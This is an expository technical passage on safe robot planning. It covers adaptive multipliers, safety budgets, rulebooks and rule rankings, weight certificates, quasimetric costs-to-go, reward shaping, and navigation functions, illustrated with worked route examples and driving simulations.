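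Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the multiplier change while the robot works. Suppose that after each trip the robot adds 0.1 × (exposure − 2.5) to λ, but never lets it fall below zero. A trip along A raises λ by 0.15 and a trip along C lowers it by 0.25. Starting from zero, the robot takes A nine times, which brings λ to 1.35, and then takes C. After that, λ fluctuates around 1.25. The rises and falls balance only if the robot takes A on 62.5% of trips, so the rule produces the right mixture without a designer calculating it.

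In this example, λ records past exposure because it is always one-tenth of the total exposure above the allowance so far. The policy must take λ as an input, because the right action depends on both λ and the robot's position. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a single policy for many values of λ and keep updating λ after training ends. A planner that searches before each action can instead put the latest λ into its combined cost.

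They prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, provided some policy meets them all by some margin. The average task reward falls short of the optimum by at most half the update step size times the square of the largest one-round deviation from a limit. For the routes, this is 0.1 × 2.5²/2, or about 0.31 m. In a simulation with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

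The guarantee holds only while the updates continue, but many training methods adjust multipliers during training and then keep the final policy. In the route example, freezing λ at 1.35 would send the robot along C on every trip, and freezing it at 1.10 would send it along A. The policy can keep training during operation, but it reacts slowly. In the monitoring example, a standard method of this kind took about 8,000 more updates to change the policy's behaviour after the multiplier crossed the switching point.

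### Carrying a safety budget in the state

A limit on the average permits nine trips in a row past the stove. That may be acceptable for wear on a motor, but not if an exposure of 4 on a single trip burns someone. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the total danger cost of every run. The robot starts with a safety budget and subtracts the danger cost of each step from it. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, and once it falls below zero, the task cost of every step becomes a large number n.

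With a budget of 3 per trip, A exceeds the limit but B and C do not, so the robot takes B, the shorter of those two. The budget also affects the robot's choices partway through a trip. With 2 units left, the robot can take a shortcut with an exposure of 1, but with 0.5 left at the same place, it cannot. A policy that ignores earlier exposure may therefore be suboptimal or break the limit, as Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*.

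Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite cost stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice they use a finite n. In one task with two linked pendulums, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high danger costs, but some of these runs reappeared when n was 10,000 or more. They attribute the reappearance to numerical problems.

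On a single-pendulum swing-up task, they added the budget to three learning algorithms and tested each over five training runs with 100 trials per run. Every trial stayed within the budget, whereas some trials exceeded it under methods that limit the average. Adding the budget to PETS, a planner that searches with a learned model, also kept the trials within it but somewhat reduced task performance. In a harder navigation task a few trials still exceeded the budget, so the guarantee for the exact optimum did not fully hold for the trained policies.

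They also removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty for exceeding it. With the two linked pendulums, the policy became overcautious, leaving part of its budget unused and doing much worse at the task. With the single pendulum, the change mattered little because the trials started from similar positions and had used similar amounts of the budget by any given time. A designer who tests from only one starting point could wrongly conclude that the robot does not need to track its budget.

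Sootla and colleagues argue that a remaining budget indicates risk during a run more clearly than a multiplier does. Designers can also change the limit after training, since the limit is the budget's starting value. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 worked at budgets of 40 and 80. However, each limit adds a state variable, which can increase the training data needed. Sootla and colleagues did not test several limits at once.

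### Why a large penalty still works for failure

These counterexamples do not contradict the theorem that a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe. The theorem applies when the allowed risk of failure is zero. Risk cannot be negative, so the best plan with zero risk lies at the end of the trade-off curve, as C does, and a dent in the middle of the curve does not rule it out. The theorem's conditions ensure that a finite penalty is enough to select that plan.

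Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. In their example, a robot can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, so the best controller takes the unsafe action with a probability of 10%. The robot always takes the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions are worth the same, so any probability from 0 to 100% is optimal. When the limit is zero, the robot only has to stay among the viable states, and choosing the best actions there is an ordinary planning problem that doesn't require random choices.

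A designer can sometimes turn an intermediate limit into a failure condition. If the robot must keep 0.5 m from a person, a weight on closeness may never produce a path with that clearance, for the same reason that λ never produces B. If the designer instead counts any approach within 0.5 m as a failure, every acceptable path has zero danger cost, and a large enough penalty makes the planner choose the best of them. The same change works for exposure. If the designer applies λ only to exposure above 3, the total cost is 10 + λ for A, 13 for B and 15 for C, so the planner takes B at any λ above 3.

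A safety budget does this for costs that build up over a run, because it makes exceeding the budget a failure that the robot can anticipate. When a run exceeds its budget, Jiang and colleagues apply a penalty of λ times its whole danger cost, and they derive finite values of λ that are large enough to enforce several kinds of limit. The probability of exceeding the budget stays below α if λ is greater than the reward lost by never exceeding it, divided by α times the budget. For the routes, the loss is 3 m and the budget is 3, so a probability of 1% gives a threshold of λ = 100. This bound is cautious, because with no randomness in the routes, any λ above 0.75 makes the planner choose B.

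The robot must also avoid states from which it can no longer stay within its budget. If it has 0.5 units left and every way to finish or stop uses at least 1, it will exceed the budget. As with the staircase, a planner that predicts only a few steps can miss this. A limit on a long-run average never becomes impossible to meet, because later trips can always make up for earlier ones. Such a limit therefore cannot become a failure condition unless the designer replaces it with a budget for a fixed period.

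## Turning a ranking of rules into weights

Weights, limits and budgets all require the designer to choose a number for each hazard. A designer with many rules may find it easier to rank them. Lexicographic planning extends to any number of ranked rules. The planner finds the plans that violate the top rule least, then keeps those that violate the second rule least, and so on down the list. It compares task costs only among the plans that remain.

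Suppose the robot that chooses between routes A, B and C has a second, lower-ranked rule to keep out of a bedroom. Route C crosses 2 m of the bedroom, while A and B avoid it. A fourth route, D, is 18 m long and avoids both the stove and the bedroom. The top rule eliminates A and B, and the second rule eliminates C, so the robot takes D.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome complies.

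A rule's score should still guide the car when it has to break that rule. If a speed rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that has already exceeded the limit has no reason to slow down. If the score is instead the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner keeps it lower. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it cannot avoid a collision. A rulebook never rules out an outcome entirely, because the car must be able to choose the least bad option when every option is bad.

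The order can be partial. The designer can give two rules equal rank or leave their relative rank open. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. When the designer ranks every rule above or below every other, this becomes lexicographic order. Designers can also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can still include weights.

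In one test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When a rule against collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above a rule against other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

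nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. With one optimisation problem per group and one for the task, the usual method would have to solve about 13 problems for every decision.

### Scores that keep the order

A planner could avoid the repeated optimisation if a single number put all plans in the same order as the ranking. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* notes that no such number exists in general when violations vary continuously. Each amount by which a plan can violate the top rule would need its own interval on the number line, to leave room for ordering plans by the lower rules, and the line cannot hold that many separate intervals. A single number would work if the planner distinguished only a finite number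 of violation levels.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, use two levels, satisfied and not satisfied. With N rules there are 2ᴺ possible combinations, and their *rank-preserving reward* puts these in the right order. Satisfying the lowest rule earns a, the next one up earns a², and the top rule earns aᴺ, where a is slightly more than 2. Each rule then earns more than all the rules below it together. With three rules and a = 2.01, the rewards are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01:

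| Rules satisfied | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 14.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 12.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.13 |
| 1 only | 8.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 6.05 |
| 2 only | 4.04 |
| 3 only | 2.01 |
| None | 0 |

Veer and colleagues add the average *robustness* over all rules to separate plans that satisfy the same rules. Robustness is positive when a plan satisfies a rule and negative when it does not, and its size is the margin by which the plan does so. They scale it to lie between −a/2 and a/2, so the average is too small to change the order in the table.

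The reward ranks plans by which rules they satisfy, but not always by how severely they violate the others. Suppose two plans both break rule 1 and satisfy the other two. The first has robustness values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second has −0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The second plan breaks the top rule nine times as badly, but it gets the higher reward because its average robustness is 0.23, against 0.03 for the first. Ranking the plans by their violation scores, as in a rulebook, would put the first plan ahead.

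The order can also fail close to a rule's limit. Veer and colleagues replace the jump in reward between breaking a rule and meeting it with a steep curve, so that they can improve plans by following the slope. With the steepness in their illustration, a plan that meets rule 1 by a margin of 0.01 earns only 57% of the reward for that rule, or 4.7. A plan that breaks rule 1 but comfortably meets the other two earns about 6.

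The smoothed reward has many local maxima, so the planner first scores 7,776 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, then refines the best one. These two searches replace up to 2ᴺ optimisation problems and took at most 0.14 seconds in simulated driving, assuming the planner knew how other vehicles would move. With the same settings throughout, the planner's car stopped for a stationary car in its lane if it was slow enough to do so. If it was too fast to stop, it changed lanes, or used the shoulder when another vehicle occupied the next lane.

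*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning* divides each rule's violation into intervals, so that a rule can have more than two levels. In its example, collision has levels 0 and 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3. The planner minimises 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + lane. The lane term is always below 4, and the progress and lane terms together are always below 32, so the sum preserves the ranking of levels. A plan that stays in its lane behind a broken-down vehicle scores 20, one that overtakes and returns to its lane scores 5, and one that collides scores 48.

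However, the planner ignores differences in violation within an interval, so it can choose a plan that breaks a higher-ranked rule more because that plan does better on a lower-ranked one. In a test with eight rules and intervals 2.5 units wide, this added up to 0.9 units of violation per rule on average. Narrower intervals reduced the error.

Both methods need weights that grow exponentially with the number of rules. With 200 rules and a = 2.01, the top weight would be about 10⁶⁰ times the lowest, far beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Planners that use whole-number levels can avoid rounding by using software that handles very large integers.

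### Weights that reproduce the ranked plan

A weighted sum only has to give the lowest cost to the plan that the ranking would choose. It can put the other plans in the wrong order, so much smaller weights can be enough. For the four routes, let w₁ be the weight on exposure and w₂ the weight on each metre of bedroom. The combined costs are 10 + 4w₁ for A, 13 + 2.5w₁ for B, 15 + 2w₂ for C and 18 for D. The planner chooses D whenever w₁ is above 2 and w₂ is above 1.5.

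Equal weights of 3 therefore work, but weights of 100 and 1 do not, because C's cost is then only 17. Making each weight much larger than the next one down, as engineers often do, does not help here because the lower weight is too small compared with the task cost.

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) characterises the weights that reproduce the ranked plan in convex problems. Hajieghrary and colleagues treat each plan as a point whose coordinates are its task cost and its violation at each priority level, or tier. They add to these points every point worse than an achievable one. With the weight on the task cost fixed at 1, the other weights set the tilt of a flat surface, just as λ set the slope of a line when there were two costs.

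They prove that the ranked plan minimises the weighted sum exactly when a surface with this tilt touches the set at the ranked plan's point and the whole set lies on one side of the surface. In geometry, such a surface *supports* the set at that point. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a weighted sum, but it means that weights can be calculated instead of tuned, because the suitable weights form a definite region.

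When the rules are linear and have hinge penalties, this region has flat sides, so a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, can find a point inside it. The method first solves the ranked problem once. At that solution, the slopes of the penalties and of any physical limits must cancel the slope of the task cost. A broken rule contributes its full weight to this balance, a rule with room to spare contributes nothing, and a rule exactly at its limit can contribute any amount from zero to its full weight. Among the weights that satisfy these conditions, the linear program finds those farthest from the region's nearest edge, and that distance is the margin for error.

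One of the paper's examples is equivalent to having a robot divide its time between a noisy job worth 2 per hour and a quiet job worth 1 per hour. The top rule limits total work to 8 hours and the second rule limits noisy work to 3, so the ranked plan is 3 hours of noisy work and 5 of quiet work. An extra hour of quiet work would earn 1 but break the top rule by one hour, so the top rule's weight must be at least 1. Replacing an hour of quiet work with noisy work would also earn 1 more but break the second rule by one hour, so that rule's weight must be at least 1 too. If the designer allows weights from 1 to 10, the linear program returns 5.5 for both, with a margin of 4.5. On 1,000 random problems, the calculated regions agreed with direct optimisation at every test point that gave a clear answer.

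Finite weights on squared hinges cannot always reproduce the ranked plan, because a squared hinge has zero slope at the limit, as in the earlier example with one constraint. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove this for several tiers. If the ranked plan stops exactly at a rule's limit and the limiting Lagrange multiplier is not zero, meaning that crossing the limit would lower the other costs, then no finite weight on that rule reproduces the ranked plan. For large weights, the plan overshoots the limit by roughly the multiplier divided by twice the weight.

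In their example, a vehicle starts at position 0 and has four steps to get as close as possible to position 10, but a safety rule forbids it from passing position 3. A comfort rule requires steps of at least 1.5, which would take it to at least 6. The ranked plan takes four steps of 0.75 and stops at 3. With squared hinges and a comfort weight of 1, the safety rule's multiplier is 15.5. Limiting the overshoot to 0.1 requires a safety weight of about 77, and limiting it to 0.01 requires a weight about ten times as large.

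### Tests in a driving simulator

Hajieghrary and colleagues work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck that develops self-driving trucks. They tested a research prototype only in simulation, using the nuPlan driving benchmark. Their rulebook had 25 rules in tiers for safety, law and comfort, and 13 of the rules affected the planner. The task was to keep to a desired speed.

The theorem requires a convex problem, and planning for a steered vehicle is not convex. The planner therefore approximates the vehicle's motion as linear around its previous plan, and the guarantee applies only to that approximation. Planning with a neural-network world model is generally not convex either, so the theorem would not guarantee that the planner finds the best plan.

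They looked for weights in 14 classes of driving scenario and found usable ones in 11. In nine of these, the weights for safety, law and comfort were nearly equal, with ratios of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. In the other two, the ratios were 168:1:1 and 1503:1:1. The rule of thumb in their planner was 100:10:1.

These ratios describe the centre of each region, but other ratios inside the region work too. In the three classes with a ratio of 1:1:1, every weight was 50 million, the midpoint of the permitted range from 1 to 100 million. The rules hardly restricted the choice there, so the result shows only that equal weights are good enough.

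A separate check tested the rule of thumb in 16 scenarios, with weights of 1,000, 100 and 10. In twelve scenarios, the ranked plan broke many comfort rules, and often no weights can reproduce such a plan exactly. The rule of thumb was right in one of the remaining four. In two others, the lowest weight was too small, as with the bedroom rule. The comfort weight was 10 but had to be at least about 89.

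Hajieghrary and colleagues call weights with a verified guarantee a *certificate*, and each certificate covers a single decision. Suppose a closed door blocks route D. The ranked plan is now C, because exposure still comes first. Equal weights of 3 gave the right plan when the door was open, but with it closed, C costs 21 and B costs 20.5, so the weighted planner wrongly takes B. Weights of 5 and 2 would be right in both cases.

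In the driving tests, no single set of weights was right at every sampled moment in any of the 14 classes. The median lifetime was one sampling interval, or 2.5 seconds. Weights from one moment were valid at another moment of the same episode in 39% of comparisons. When Hajieghrary and colleagues sampled one episode every 0.1 seconds, the median certificate had expired by the next sample, and the longest lasted 0.3 seconds. Certificates lasted longer where the same rules stayed at their limits, and they stayed valid at every sample in the two classes where the set of rules at their limits never changed. The short lifetimes reduce the savings in computation, because calculating a new certificate requires solving the ranked problem first.

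Hajieghrary and colleagues also ran the simulated car with one fixed set of calculated weights per class. Of the car's legal violations, 46% matched violations by the ranked planner, up from 23% with the rule of thumb. This measures agreement with the ranked planner, not safety. When they compared the violations themselves in order of priority, the calculated weights did better in five classes, did worse in four and tied in two.

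The weighted planner took a median of 1.1 seconds per decision and the ranked planner took 10.9 seconds, both too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. A third version, which switched to the ranked planner whenever the pattern of satisfied tiers differed from the pattern at calibration, took 6.1 seconds. In a separate test, comparing the patterns detected only 55% of expired certificates.

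### Strict ranking and trivial gains

A strict ranking of rules needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the order. Censi and colleagues argue that the ranking of safety and liability rules should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers. They add that if a car learns local driving habits from data and ranks those learned rules below safety, even malicious data cannot make it sacrifice safety to follow them.

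Hajieghrary and colleagues found some support for ranking in their simulations. Their ranked planner did better than an older single-tier planner in 12 of 16 scenarios. The older planner's car typically overlapped another vehicle in seven scenarios. The ranked planner eliminated the overlap in six of these and greatly reduced it in the seventh, though it introduced a small overlap in another scenario. These improvements came with a median increase of 596% in comfort violations.

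Following the ranking strictly at each decision does not guarantee the best-ranked drive overall, because the best decision now can lead to a worse situation later. The version that switched between weights and ranking did better than the fully ranked planner in nine of 11 scenarios and worse in one. Hajieghrary and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

The drawback of strict ranking is that a trivial safety gain can outweigh any other loss. In an example from *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning*, a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 beats one with 3.006 and 2 because its violation of the top rule is 0.001 smaller. If a learned model predicts the violations, a difference that small may just be prediction error.

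A tolerance would make the planner ignore such small differences, but comparing plans in pairs can then produce a cycle. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and three routes have exposures of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and lengths of 15, 12 and 10 m. The second route beats the first because it is shorter, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because it is safer by more than the tolerance. Grouping exposures into fixed intervals avoids such cycles, but a tiny difference still decides between two plans on either side of an interval's edge.

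*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule an acceptable level of risk and ranks plans only by the excess above it. Plans that meet the threshold for a collision rule therefore tie on that rule, even if some have a lower collision risk, and are compared on lower-ranked rules. This also avoids cycles in the ranking. Each rule can measure risk differently, for example by its average violation or by *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

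In a simulated highway merge, the rules, from most to least important, were to avoid collisions, not make the car behind brake hard, keep a three-second gap, and keep the ride comfortable. The initial plan met the collision threshold, so the algorithm moved to the braking rule, whose threshold the plan exceeded by 0.28 m/s². It found a plan within that threshold in under a millisecond, not counting the time to simulate other drivers.

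The designer still has to choose a threshold for each rule. If no plan meets the threshold for the top rule, the planner picks the plan that exceeds it by the least, and a difference of 0.001 can again outweigh all the lower-ranked rules.

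## Which mathematical properties survive when costs are added

Adding a danger cost, whatever its weight, changes the number that the planner minimises, and some planning methods work only if that number has certain mathematical properties. One example is planning through subgoals. A robot on a long trip can pick a doorway as a subgoal, then add the estimated cost of reaching it to the estimated cost of continuing from there. Each is an estimate of a *cost-to-go*, the lowest total cost of getting from one state to another. The method works only if the costs-to-go of different trips are consistent with each other.

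### Danger that accumulates along the path

A *quasimetric* is a distance that may differ between the two directions, just as climbing a hill takes more effort than descending it. It is never negative and is zero from a state to itself. It also obeys the *triangle inequality*, which means the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

Kobanda and Radji (2026), in *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces*, prove that a cost-to-go is a quasimetric if it accumulates from local effort. They assign an effort per unit of time to every combination of state and velocity, and assume that this effort is at least c times the speed, for some positive constant c. The cost of a path is the total effort along it, and the cost-to-go from one state to another is the lowest cost of any permitted path between them, or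 infinity if there is none.

Effort is never negative, so no path has a negative cost. A robot already at its destination can stay there for an arbitrarily short time, so its cost-to-go is zero. Travelling between two different points costs at least c times the distance between them, so the cost is zero only when the points are the same. For any ε > 0, there are paths from x to y and from y to z that each cost within ε of the lowest possible cost. Joining them gives a path from x to z, so the cost-to-go from x to z is at most the sum of the two costs-to-go plus 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the triangle inequality holds.

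The joined path must also be a permitted path. If the state recorded only position, the joined path could have a robot arrive at the doorway heading north at full speed and instantly leave heading east, which no real robot can do. Including velocity in the state prevents this.

If danger is also a nonnegative rate, such as exposure per second beside a stove, then adding λ times this rate to the effort keeps the total at or above c times the speed for every λ ≥ 0. Every step of the proof still works, so the combined cost-to-go is a quasimetric. This is a simple consequence of the published theorem, which does not cover danger. The result depends on including the task cost, because danger alone would give a cost of zero between any two points in a room without hazards.

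In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) use a looser definition of a quasimetric, which allows a distance of zero between different states. They prove that the optimal cost-to-go of every goal-reaching problem is a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the optimal cost-to-go of some such problem. They explain that the triangle inequality holds because the plans from x to z through y are only some of the plans from x to z, so the best of them can't cost less than the best plan overall. The costs of a suboptimal controller can violate the inequality.

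A neural network whose structure guarantees a quasimetric can therefore represent any danger cost that accumulates along the path. Wang and colleagues train such a network by pushing states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each observed step no larger than that step's cost. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut. In a simulation of a car that must build up speed to climb a hill, theirs was the only tested method that accurately recovered the true distances. If each step's cost included λ times its danger, the same training would produce the combined cost-to-go, but designers would have to repeat it for each new λ.

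Many latent planners use a task cost that violates the triangle inequality even before a safety cost is added. With squared distance between codes, for example, moving from 0 to 2 on a line costs 4 directly but only 2 in total through the point at 1. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, train a directed distance to match the number of steps between two moments of a recorded demonstration. In a block-pushing task, its rank correlation with the true number of steps was 0.95, against 0.65 for ordinary latent distance. Planning with it raised success in a two-room task from 97.4% to 100%. For tasks that depend on contact with objects, however, they kept the new training but planned with latent distance.

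It is less clear how much the quasimetric structure itself contributes. In all three settings that Destrade and colleagues tested, a quasimetric cost gave a higher success rate than a Euclidean cost trained the same way (71% against 63%, 96% against 94%, and 63% against 49%). The advantage appeared even where the true cost was the same in both directions, and they suggest that the quasimetric form helps by making the network more flexible. Euclidean distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so the comparison does not test whether that property helps.

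### Other ways to charge for danger

Designers also penalize danger in ways that do not accumulate step by step. The results below follow from short calculations using the definition of a quasimetric, not from published theorems about danger costs.

Suppose the safety penalty for a trip depends only on the danger of the state where it ends. The triangle inequality still holds, because a trip through a subgoal adds the subgoal's penalty to the destination's. But the distance from a state to itself is no longer zero, because it includes the penalty for that state's danger. In practice, the bigger drawback is that routes A and C get the same penalty because they end in the same place, so the planner takes the short route past the stove at every λ.

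Other forms depend on the whole trip. Consider a trip with two legs, each with a total exposure of 1 and a highest danger level of 1:

| What the designer charges for | First leg | Second leg | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exposure above a budget of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Square of total exposure | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Highest danger level | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The triangle inequality requires a whole trip to cost no more than its two legs together. Penalizing only exposure above a budget breaks this property, and so does squaring the total. A planner that adds up the costs of separate legs would then treat a trip as within budget when it is not. For the same reason, the earlier remedy of applying λ only to exposure above 3, which makes the planner choose route B, works when the planner scores complete routes but not when it adds up separately scored legs.

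Including the remaining budget in the state, as Sootla and colleagues do, makes the costs of the two legs add up to the cost of the whole trip. The first leg uses up the budget, so the second starts with none left and costs 1.

In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) study a combined cost with a similar problem, but their second cost is mental effort instead of danger. They add the cost of the information an agent needs for its decisions to the cost of travel, and measure that information against the agent's average behaviour over the trip. An agent that always goes east, or always goes north, doesn't need to know where it is. One that goes east and then north has to know when to turn, so the whole trip can cost more than its two legs combined.

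The triangle inequality ensures only that the sum of the legs' costs is never lower than the cost of the whole path, which does not guarantee that a planner can add up legs. The highest danger level and the weighted maximum that Wilde and colleagues use in place of a sum both satisfy the inequality, yet adding up legs would pick the wrong path in the earlier doorway example.

Negative danger costs can leave a planning problem with no lowest-cost path. Suppose each metre of travel costs 1, and a designer rewards safe travel by subtracting 2 for each metre in a marked corridor. Each metre there then costs −1, so the robot can keep lowering its total cost by driving back and forth. A bonus of 0.5 per metre would avoid this, because each metre would still cost 0.5. Designers can create negative costs by accident. For example, a common penalty is the negative logarithm of the clearance from an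 obstacle in metres, which is negative when the clearance exceeds 1 m.

### Adding costs-to-go learned separately

To avoid retraining for every λ, a designer might train one network to predict the lowest task cost-to-go and another to predict the lowest danger cost-to-go, then add λ times the second to the first. The sum never exceeds the lowest combined cost, because no route can have a task cost or a danger cost below its respective minimum. But the sum can be too low, because the two minimums may come from different routes.

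Of the routes past the stove, A is the shortest, at 10 m, and C has the lowest exposure, at 0. At λ = 1, these two minimums add up to 10, but no route has a total cost that low. The totals are 14 for A, 15.5 for B and 15 for C.

This error can change which route the robot takes. Suppose these routes all start through a door on the left, and a door on the right leads to a 12 m route with no exposure. The separate networks' estimates add up to 10 for the left door and 12 for the right, so the robot goes left, although the true costs are 14 and 12. Testing whether the sum is a quasimetric would not reveal the mistake, because the sum of two quasimetrics is also a quasimetric.

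Predicting both costs for the same route can overestimate the lowest combined cost. If both networks predict costs for the shortest route, the sum is 10 + 4λ. This is correct at λ = 1, but at λ = 2 it gives 18, although route C would cost 15. A single network that takes λ as an input, like the policies of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, could learn the correct value for each weight.

A latent planner can make the same error without a second network. If it includes safety costs for the steps it predicts but then adds only an estimate of the remaining task cost, it treats the rest of the trip as safe.

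An underestimate of the remaining cost is useful in graph search. Algorithms such as A* decide which partial path to extend by adding its cost so far to an estimate of its remaining cost. They are certain to find the best path if the estimate is *admissible*, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Because danger costs are never negative, an estimate that was admissible for the task alone stays admissible when the designer adds them. The sum of the separate task and danger costs-to-go is also admissible. It is at least as close to the true remaining cost as the task-only estimate, so the search usually examines fewer paths.

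Wang and colleagues show that a quasimetric that never overestimates the cost of a single step also never overestimates the cost of a complete path, so it is admissible. A trained network may slightly violate the single-step condition. Bai and Xiong's training targets do not guarantee admissibility, because a demonstration may have taken a longer route than necessary, so its number of steps is an upper bound on the true distance.

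### Danger terms that cancel out

Penalising a robot for moving towards a hazard and rewarding it for moving away has no effect if the robot plans optimally over the whole task.

Let Φ be a number that rises as the robot gets closer to the stove, and let each step cost an extra λ times the change in Φ. If Φ rises from 0 to 5 as the robot approaches the stove on route A and then falls back to 0, the extra cost is 5λ on the way in and −5λ on the way out. The total extra cost of any path is λ times the difference between Φ at the end and Φ at the start. Routes A and C start and end at the same points, so their extra costs are equal and the robot takes A at every λ.

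*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves in general that *potential-based shaping* leaves the best action in each state unchanged. This method assigns each state a potential, Φ, and adds a term to the reward at each step. When later rewards are discounted by γ per step, the term is γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on this result, proves it by showing that the extra term shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting: the terms add up to zero around any loop, so the robot gains no extra reward by going in circles.

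Ng and colleagues also prove that any added term that is not a potential difference can change the optimal policy in some problem, unless it only rescales the rewards. A danger cost is supposed to change the policy, so it must not be a potential difference. Removing the credit for moving away from danger is enough to meet this condition. Route A then costs 10 + 5λ, and the robot takes route C at any λ above 1.

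The theorem applies to robots that optimise over the whole task. For a planner with a short horizon, the added cost is λ times the potential at the end of the plan minus the potential at the start. Every plan has the same start, so this cost in effect penalises only danger at the endpoint. It can discourage the robot from ending a plan beside the stove, but not from passing the stove partway through a plan.

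Shaping can also affect a robot while it is still learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on several learning algorithms as changing their initial estimates of each action's value. A potential could therefore make a robot avoid the stove in early trials, but this effect would disappear as the robot approached the optimal policy.

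### Moving downhill around obstacles

Some controllers compute one function of the robot's state and move in the direction in which it falls fastest, rather than comparing complete routes. Such a controller can be safe and still fail, because the slopes of the task cost and the danger cost can cancel and leave the robot stuck.

The slopes also limit how much a prediction error can change the combined cost. If a change of 1 m in position changes the task cost by at most K and the danger cost by at most M, it changes the combined cost by at most K + λM. With K and M both equal to 1, a prediction error of 5 cm can change the combined cost by up to 0.1 at λ = 1 and by up to about 5 at λ = 100. A large safety weight therefore amplifies the effect of the world model's errors as well as the effect of the dangers it predicts.

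*Navigation functions*, which Rimon and Koditschek developed, are designed to prevent a robot from getting stuck. Let f be the task cost, which is zero at the goal, and let β be a number that is zero at the edge of any obstacle and positive in free space. The navigation function is

φ = f / (fᵏ + β)^(1/k)

The navigation function equals 0 at the goal and 1 at the edge of every obstacle. A robot that starts where the function is below 1 and always moves toward lower values can never reach an edge, whatever the value of the tuning parameter k.

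Whether the robot reaches the goal depends on k. The formula for the slope of φ divides the push away from obstacles by k, so raising k weakens this push except close to an obstacle. *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro, 2016) proves that, for suitable obstacles, the robot reaches the goal from almost every starting point if k is above a threshold. The exceptions are starting points that lead exactly to a saddle, where φ falls to the left and right but not straight ahead. With penalties on failure, the danger term had to be strong enough to make the robot safe, but here the robot is safe in any case, and the danger term has to be weak enough to let it reach the goal.

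A threshold always exists for round obstacles that do not overlap and a task cost that rises equally in all directions. Paternain and colleagues extend the result to oval obstacles and stretched task costs. In that case, a threshold exists if the ratio of the task cost's greatest curvature to its least, multiplied by the same ratio for the obstacle, is below 1 + d/r, where d is the distance from the goal to the obstacle's centre and r is the obstacle's largest radius.

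In one simulation, an obstacle with a radius of 2 stood 4 units from the goal, so the limit was 3. The task cost curved three times as sharply in one direction as in the other, which failed the condition, and the robot got stuck behind the obstacle. With the obstacle on a different side of the goal, the robot reached it even though the condition still failed, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

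*Correct-by-Construction Navigation Functions with Application to Sensor Based Robot Navigation* (2021) describes choosing k as one of the main difficulties of the method and presents a version that calculates k from the number of obstacles. The original formula fails for wide obstacles, which *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) addresses by correcting the direction of movement.

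### Combining Lyapunov and barrier functions

Control engineers often use a *control Lyapunov function*, V, to prove that a robot will reach its goal. V is lowest at the goal, and from every other state some action lowers it. They use a *control barrier function*, B, to prove that some action always keeps the robot out of the unsafe region. In 2016 Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed combining them as V + λB plus a constant, where B is positive in the unsafe region. This sum has the same form as a task cost plus a weighted safety cost.

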